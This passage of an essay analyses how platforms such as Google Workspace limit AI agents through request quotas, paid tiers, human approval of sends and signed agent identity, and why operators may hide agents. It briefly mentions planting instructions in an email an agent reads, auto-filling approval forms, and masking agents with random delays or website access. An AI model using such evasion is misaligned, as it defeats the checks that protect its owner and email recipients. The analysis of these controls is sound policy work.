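No one can write 1,095 books in a year without software, so Amazon's cap hardly affects human authors. It still lets someone with an AI model publish a new book every eight hours. The arXiv cap is much closer to what a productive researcher might submit, so it restricts a person with an agent far more. It also delays some people who write quickly or finish several projects at once.

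### Limiting the total

A platform that uses a per-user cap to hold the total fixed has to lower the cap as the number of users grows. If arXiv's moderators could handle 40,000 papers a month and all 33,800 submitters in the earlier example used their full allowance, the cap would have to be about 1.2 papers a month each. If the number of submitters doubled, the cap would have to fall to 0.6, or about seven papers a year, and existing researchers would lose half their allowance even if they had done nothing wrong.

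The alternative is to limit the total directly. arXiv could process 40,000 papers a month and make the rest wait. At October's submission rate, the queue would grow by 2,152 papers a month and reach nearly 26,000 after a year. A per-user cap would still help by stopping a few heavy submitters from filling the queue.

Email has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a million people each send 30 messages a day, and AI assistants raise that to 300. The total rises from 30 million to 300 million, but each person still uses only 15% of Google Workspace's daily allowance. Most of these messages might be reasonable on their own, such as a request for a quote or a question to a researcher. Someone who used to get ten such requests a day would get 100, and there would be no spammer to block because the increase would be spread across many ordinary senders.

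A limit on the receiving side would hold no matter how many accounts or people were sending. For instance, a mailbox could accept only 20 messages a day from strangers. But if 100 arrived, 80 would have to wait or go unread, and a message the owner wanted would be no more likely to get through than the others unless the provider could tell them apart. An attacker with many cheap accounts could also fill all 20 places each morning.

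## Separate quotas for AI agents

Google Workspace counts emails sent by a user and by the user's agent toward the same limit. If a freelancer's agent sends 2,000 emails in a morning, Google blocks new messages from the account for up to 24 hours, so the freelancer can't email a client an invoice that afternoon. Likewise, an agent that publishes 50 posts in a morning from a free X account leaves its owner unable to post. An outsider could cause the same lockout on purpose by planting instructions in an email the agent reads.

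A separate allowance would prevent this. If Google let the agent send only 100 of the 2,000 messages, the owner would always have 1,900 left. At one recipient per message, the number of strangers the agent could reach in 30 days would also fall from 60,000 to 3,000.

A separate quota works only if the platform can identify which messages come from the agent. An agent that uses Gmail's website with its owner's password looks much like its owner. The operator can give the agent its own account, but then the agent gets a second full quota instead of a small share of the owner's.

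Google handles this differently across its products. Google Cloud sets no quotas for its MCP servers, the gateways through which agents use its services, though the quotas of the underlying products may apply. An agent could therefore use up an allowance that a company's other programs need. Google's *Usage limits* states that all calls from a service account, which belongs to software instead of a person, count as coming from one account, so ten agents sharing a service account also share one user's limit.

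### Google's rules for Workspace

In Workspace, Google has begun to count agents separately. It released a preview of an MCP server for Gmail in April 2026, according to Google's *Gmail API release notes*, which give creating drafts and labelling messages as examples of what an agent could do with it. The other changes came in stages:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1 May 2026 | New quotas for the Gmail, Calendar and Drive interfaces, at first only for new projects |
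| 24 November 2026 | Two usage tiers begin, one free and one that will be paid |
| 1 February 2027 | Agents must use Google's MCP servers or its command-line tool |
| 1 April 2027 | Charges begin in the paid tier, and projects outside it lose any higher limits |

A project is a developer's registration with Google, and one project can serve thousands of users. When Google introduced the May quotas, it expected fewer than 1% of active developers to need more than the standard allowance.

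Google's November announcement, *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026), came with new contract terms. Under the main clause, quoted in Smith's *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (2026), any tool driven by an AI agent "must use a Google MCP". The command-line tool is also acceptable, according to gabrielanhaia's *Google Moves Workspace Agents to MCP on Feb 1*.

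In the free Standard Tier, Google allows each project 5,000 MCP requests a day for each product, such as Gmail or Drive. All of the project's users share this quota, so 1,000 users would get an average of five requests each. Drive's MCP server lets one user look up files 3,000 times a minute, so one runaway agent could exhaust the project's allowance in less than two minutes. The other 999 users' agents would then have no access to Drive through that project until midnight in California. The users could still use Drive's website because the agents' quota is separate.

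Developers who need more can join the Scaled Tier. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) gives its prices as $0.10 to $0.50 per 1,000 MCP requests, depending on the type of request. Google will charge from the first request. A project's 6,000 requests a day would cost between $18 and $90 over 30 days, which is probably less than the cost of running the AI model.

The bill could be much larger if an agent gets stuck. Google also charges for failed tool calls, because the server reports the failure in a response that technically counts as successful. An agent that retried a failed lookup 3,000 times a minute would make 4.32 million requests a day, which would cost $432 even at the lowest price. In the Standard Tier, the same agent would stop after 5,000 requests and its developer would pay nothing.

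### The older interfaces

Before MCP, agents reached Workspace through REST APIs, the same interfaces other software used. The APIs will still work for agents after 1 February, but Google will hold agents that use them directly to the Standard Tier's limits, even if the developer pays for more. Smith describes the resulting access as slow and in breach of the terms.

The standard limit for Drive's REST API is 325,000 units a minute for each user, and creating a file uses 50 units. An agent using this API could therefore create 6,500 files in a minute, and Google sets no daily limit on such requests. An agent that follows the new rule and uses the free MCP server can create at most 5,000 files a day. For an agent that works on Drive in bulk, the reason to switch is the contract, not the quota, because the old interface allows it to create far more files.

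Ordinary software can keep using the REST APIs and still get higher limits. A developer whose project serves only their own organisation can declare this and ask for a larger REST quota without joining the paid tier. This exception doesn't raise the limits on MCP requests.

### Requests and emails

A request quota limits how often a program can call Google's interface. The limit of 2,000 emails a day applies to all email the account sends, however the agent connects.

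Under the May quotas, each user of a new project gets 6,000 units a minute in the Gmail API, according to Nylas. Sending a message uses 100 units, according to de Mello, an engineering manager. An agent can therefore send 60 emails a minute and reach Google's daily sending limit after 33 minutes. In May, Google also said it planned to charge projects that use more than 80 million units a day. That threshold is equivalent to 800,000 emails, or the full daily allowances of 400 Workspace accounts.

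The MCP quota doesn't reduce what a single account can send either, because 2,000 emails use only two-fifths of the 5,000 requests. It has much more effect on a developer with many users. Agents run through one free project can send at most 5,000 emails a day in total, however many accounts take part, while the separate limits on 1,000 accounts would allow two million. But a developer in the Scaled Tier could pay for all two million requests, at $200 to $1,000 a day. A dishonest developer might also register several projects, and the limit would then depend on how well Google links them.

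### Sending tools and approval

Two days after the announcement, most developers' agents couldn't send email through Google's MCP server. Smith reported on 26 November that the tools for sending, replying and forwarding required "partner access". Anthropic already advertised these functions in its connector for Claude, while an independent developer's agent could only write drafts for its owner to send.

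The documentation changed the next day. *Google documents seven new Gmail MCP operations* (Kowalski, 2026) lists sending, replying and forwarding among the additions. For independent developers, this removed Google's strictest limit on agents' email, since an agent that can only write drafts has a sending quota of zero.

Google's main replacement for that limit is human approval. According to Parekh, Google says its MCP servers require the user to confirm before an agent sends email, changes who can see a Drive file or makes bulk edits. Google has a guide for developers on handling these approvals with "form elicitation", in which the MCP server asks the program running the agent to show the user a form and return the answer.

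Approval also limits volume, because it takes a person's time. At ten seconds per email, approving 2,000 emails would take more than five and a half hours. But if each email can go to 500 people, an agent can reach 2,000 people with four approvals, which take 40 seconds. An owner who has approved 50 harmless emails that morning may approve the next one without reading it.

A malicious operator will approve the messages. They could write a program that fills in the form automatically, unless Google has another way to check that a person answered. Approval therefore mainly protects people who want to control their agent, and people who would otherwise receive messages it sent by mistake.

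Anthropic's business plans include an option to turn off Claude's own approval requests, and it is also unclear how this fits with Google's requirement. If Google enforces confirmation itself, turning off Claude's requests wouldn't let the agent send without confirmation. If Google leaves confirmation to trusted partners, the protection depends on each partner's settings.

### How a platform recognises an agent

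Smith reports that Google now shows developers a checkbox for declaring AI use when they register a program that requests access to people's accounts. Google's terms forbid disguising an agent to avoid the rules. If a developer breaks the terms, Google can restrict the program's access or suspend the developer's account.

The definition of an agent is broad. It doesn't cover a nightly backup program that always follows the same steps, but Smith thinks it plausibly covers a personal script that passes someone's inbox to a language model. Such a script might only sort mail. Google hasn't explained how it will treat hobby projects.

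A checkbox works only if developers answer honestly. Signed identity gives a platform better evidence. Web Bot Auth, a scheme that engineers have been developing through the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, works roughly as follows:

1. The company that runs an agent creates a pair of linked keys. It publishes one on its website and keeps the other secret.
2. The agent uses the secret key to sign each request it sends to another website, and the signature includes an expiry time.
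3. The other website looks up the published key and checks that it matches the signature.

A website can give a known company's agents their own quota if they sign their requests with a secret key, because an impostor without the key can't produce a valid signature. A signature identifies agents more reliably than an internet address, which many unrelated programs may share, or the name a program gives for itself, which anyone can copy.

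A valid signature identifies the company behind an agent, but usually not the person using it. If an assistant has a million users and signs all their requests with the same key, a limit of 1,000 requests a day per key would make the assistant useless. A limit per user requires the company to tell the website which user each request is for, and the website has to trust that the company isn't inventing users to get a larger allowance. Payment firms' credentials for agents partly avoid this problem, because a particular customer has to authorise each credential.

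The scheme also can't identify agents that don't sign their requests. An unsigned request may come from a person, an old program or an agent whose operator doesn't want to declare it.

### The incentive to hide

A platform that gives declared agents a lower quota than everyone else gives them a reason not to declare themselves. Let *q*ᵤ be the daily quota for an undeclared account and *q*ₐ the lower quota for a declared agent. If the operator gains *g* from each extra action, has a daily chance *p* of getting caught and would then lose *F*, hiding pays when

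**g × (qᵤ − qₐ) > p × F**

Suppose Gmail allowed declared agents 100 emails a day and everyone else 2,000, and it caught 1% of hidden agents each day. The generic scam in the earlier phishing example earned $0.25 per message, so a scammer who hid an agent could send 1,900 more emails and earn another $475 a day. Getting caught would have to cost the scammer more than $47,500 to deter this. But the scammer might lose only an account that cost $100 to bring up to Google's full limits.

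An honest company that gains one cent from each extra email would earn only $19 a day by hiding its agent. A loss of more than $1,900 would deter it, and losing email for the whole company would probably cost far more. So the company declares its agent and gets 100 emails a day, while the scammer hides its agent and keeps 2,000. The stricter quota then applies mostly to the operators who needed it least, though it would still limit their agents' mistakes. A platform that counted only declared agents would also greatly underestimate how many it has.

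Rewards for declaring could offset this. Google offers some through its MCP servers and command-line tool, which it says lower the cost of running an agent and make security reviews easier. A platform could also give signed agents access to functions that it blocks for unknown software, or show them fewer captchas.

A platform could remove the incentive by giving every unproven account the low limit, whether a person or an agent uses it. In the example, an undeclared account would start at 100 emails a day and earn more through good conduct, so the scammer would gain nothing by hiding the agent. But a person who has just opened an account to invite 300 people to a wedding would have to spread the invitations over three days.

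Higher penalties would help too, but only if the platform can detect hidden agents. Regular timing or superhuman speed might reveal them, though an agent can easily wait a random number of seconds between actions. An agent that reaches a strict limit in the official interface may switch to the website, where its requests aren't tied to any developer's project.

Some companies refuse agents entirely, which gives operators an even stronger reason to hide them. Parekh reports that Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent from its store in September 2026, while Shopify allowed it, and that large banks began locking agents out of customer accounts in October.

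### Protection or an agent tax

In November, a Google spokesperson said the company aimed to "safeguard user data and protect our infrastructure from automated misuse", a statement Parekh quotes from The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data*. In May, Google had named two risks, abuse of its interfaces and "unintended large-scale data egress", meaning large amounts of data leaving its systems.

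A limit on requests is a rough way to control the second risk, because one request might fetch a shopping list and another a firm's entire customer database. The free MCP allowance still lets an agent download 5,000 Drive files a day, which may be everything a small firm has. Google also plans to limit data through the ordinary Drive API to one tebibyte per project per day, but doesn't enforce this yet. Even that limit would allow about a million documents of one megabyte each. Other terms address the problem more directly. Smith reports that developers may process Workspace data only for tasks the user has authorised, and must delete it when the user disconnects.

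Business customers and developers objected to the changes. Guido Appenzeller, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has built its own agents on Workspace, said the firm might have to leave Gmail. "You are in their walled garden," Appenzeller wrote. Peter Liu, whose company Compound makes agents for financial services, has to rebuild the connection to customers' calendars and believes Google wants to constrain what agents can do. This burdens Liu's company, but safety rules are also supposed to constrain agents, so the complaint doesn't settle whether the rule is good.

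The charges treat agents worse than other software. In the Scaled Tier, a developer's ordinary programs can make seven million free requests a day to create or edit Drive files. An agent has no free allowance there, so the same number of requests through the MCP server would cost between $700 and $3,500. In that sense the critics are right to see a tax on agents. Google might answer that MCP requests cost it more to handle, since its servers summarise data for the agent instead of returning it as is. Google hasn't published figures showing whether the price matches the extra cost.

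Google told The Information that more than 99% of active developers who use agents with Workspace will stay within the free limits. Because this figure counts developers rather than users, the charges could still affect most people who use an agent with Gmail if the rest include the developers of the most popular assistants.

Critics such as Joshua McKenty, head of the security company Polyguard, also fear that Google will give its own assistants privileges that other companies' assistants don't get. Google says its own agents follow the same rules. But Google's payments for its own agents' requests stay within the company, while a competitor's payments are a real expense. The terms also ban developers from using Workspace data to build a competing Workspace product, and let Google impose a 30-day limit on how long they keep indexes built from that data. Under that limit, an outside assistant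 that uses an index of last year's contracts would have to rebuild it every month.

Large partners had an advantage while only they could send email, but that seems to have lasted just a few days. It is harder to judge whether partners keep other privileges, because Google hadn't said who qualifies.

The price does very little to prevent harm. At $0.50 per 1,000 requests, it would take 0.2% of the scammer's $250 in earnings per 1,000 messages. It gives developers a reason to avoid wasteful requests, which fits Google's aim of protecting its infrastructure better than it fits the aim of protecting email recipients.

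### Relying on a limit that someone else controls

An operator might want to tell a customer or an insurer that its agent can't email more than 2,000 strangers a day, but that is true only as long as Google keeps the limit. Microsoft dropped its planned cap on external recipients after customers objected, X exempts paying subscribers from its limit on posts, and Google now sells larger request quotas.

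Platforms sometimes give notice of changes. Google announced the February rule 69 days ahead and the April charges 128 days ahead, longer than the 90 days it had promised for charges. It had earlier planned the charges for "later in 2026", according to its *Usage limits* for Calendar, but delayed them. These notices are for developers who might lose something, and a platform has much less reason to warn anybody when it raises a limit. AWS, for example, may raise a good customer's email quota automatically. An operator that calculated its agent's maximum harm from the old quota would then have too low a figure.

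Each platform also sees only the activity on its own service. An agent with one Google Workspace account, one Exchange Online mailbox and one free X account could contact 12,500 people in a day without exceeding any limit. If Google blocked it for spam, Microsoft and X wouldn't necessarily find out.

An operator can rely less on the platform by setting a lower limit itself. If the operator's own mail system stops the agent at 60 emails a day, that limit applies whether Google allows 2,000 or 3,000. The operator should then treat Google's limit as a backup in case its own fails, and check the published figure from time to time.

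A regulator has more options because it can set the quota. Brazil's central bank set the caps on Pix transfers, and banks can't drop them even if customers find them inconvenient. The EU's 2018 payment regulation, which contains the €30 limit for small payments, also has a quota for software. An app that collects a customer's bank account information may fetch it whenever the customer actively asks. Otherwise, the app may fetch it at most four times in 24 hours, unless the bank agrees to more with the customer's consent.

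This rule is close to a separate quota for agents, but it depends on whether a person is asking, not on the kind of software making the request. Developers of simple scripts and AI agents face the same rule, so neither group gains by misdescribing its programs. They could still gain by pretending that the customer is present, so the bank would need some way to check.

Legal requirements of this kind are harder to find outside payments. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee and stop high-risk AI systems, but it sets no maximum number of actions. That duty concerns the AI system and those who provide or use it, so a company probably couldn't meet it by citing Gmail's sending limit. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, recommends rate limits in its 2025 list of the main risks in applications built on language models. It recommends them to reduce damage and gain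 time for monitoring, not to prevent an agent from misusing its powers.

A regulator that wanted to give companies credit for limits that platforms choose themselves would need commitments that platforms don't usually make. A platform could promise to publish each limit, announce increases as well as cuts, and report how often agents reach it. Without those reports, nobody outside the platform can tell whether a quota regularly stops runaway agents or is so high that they never reach it.
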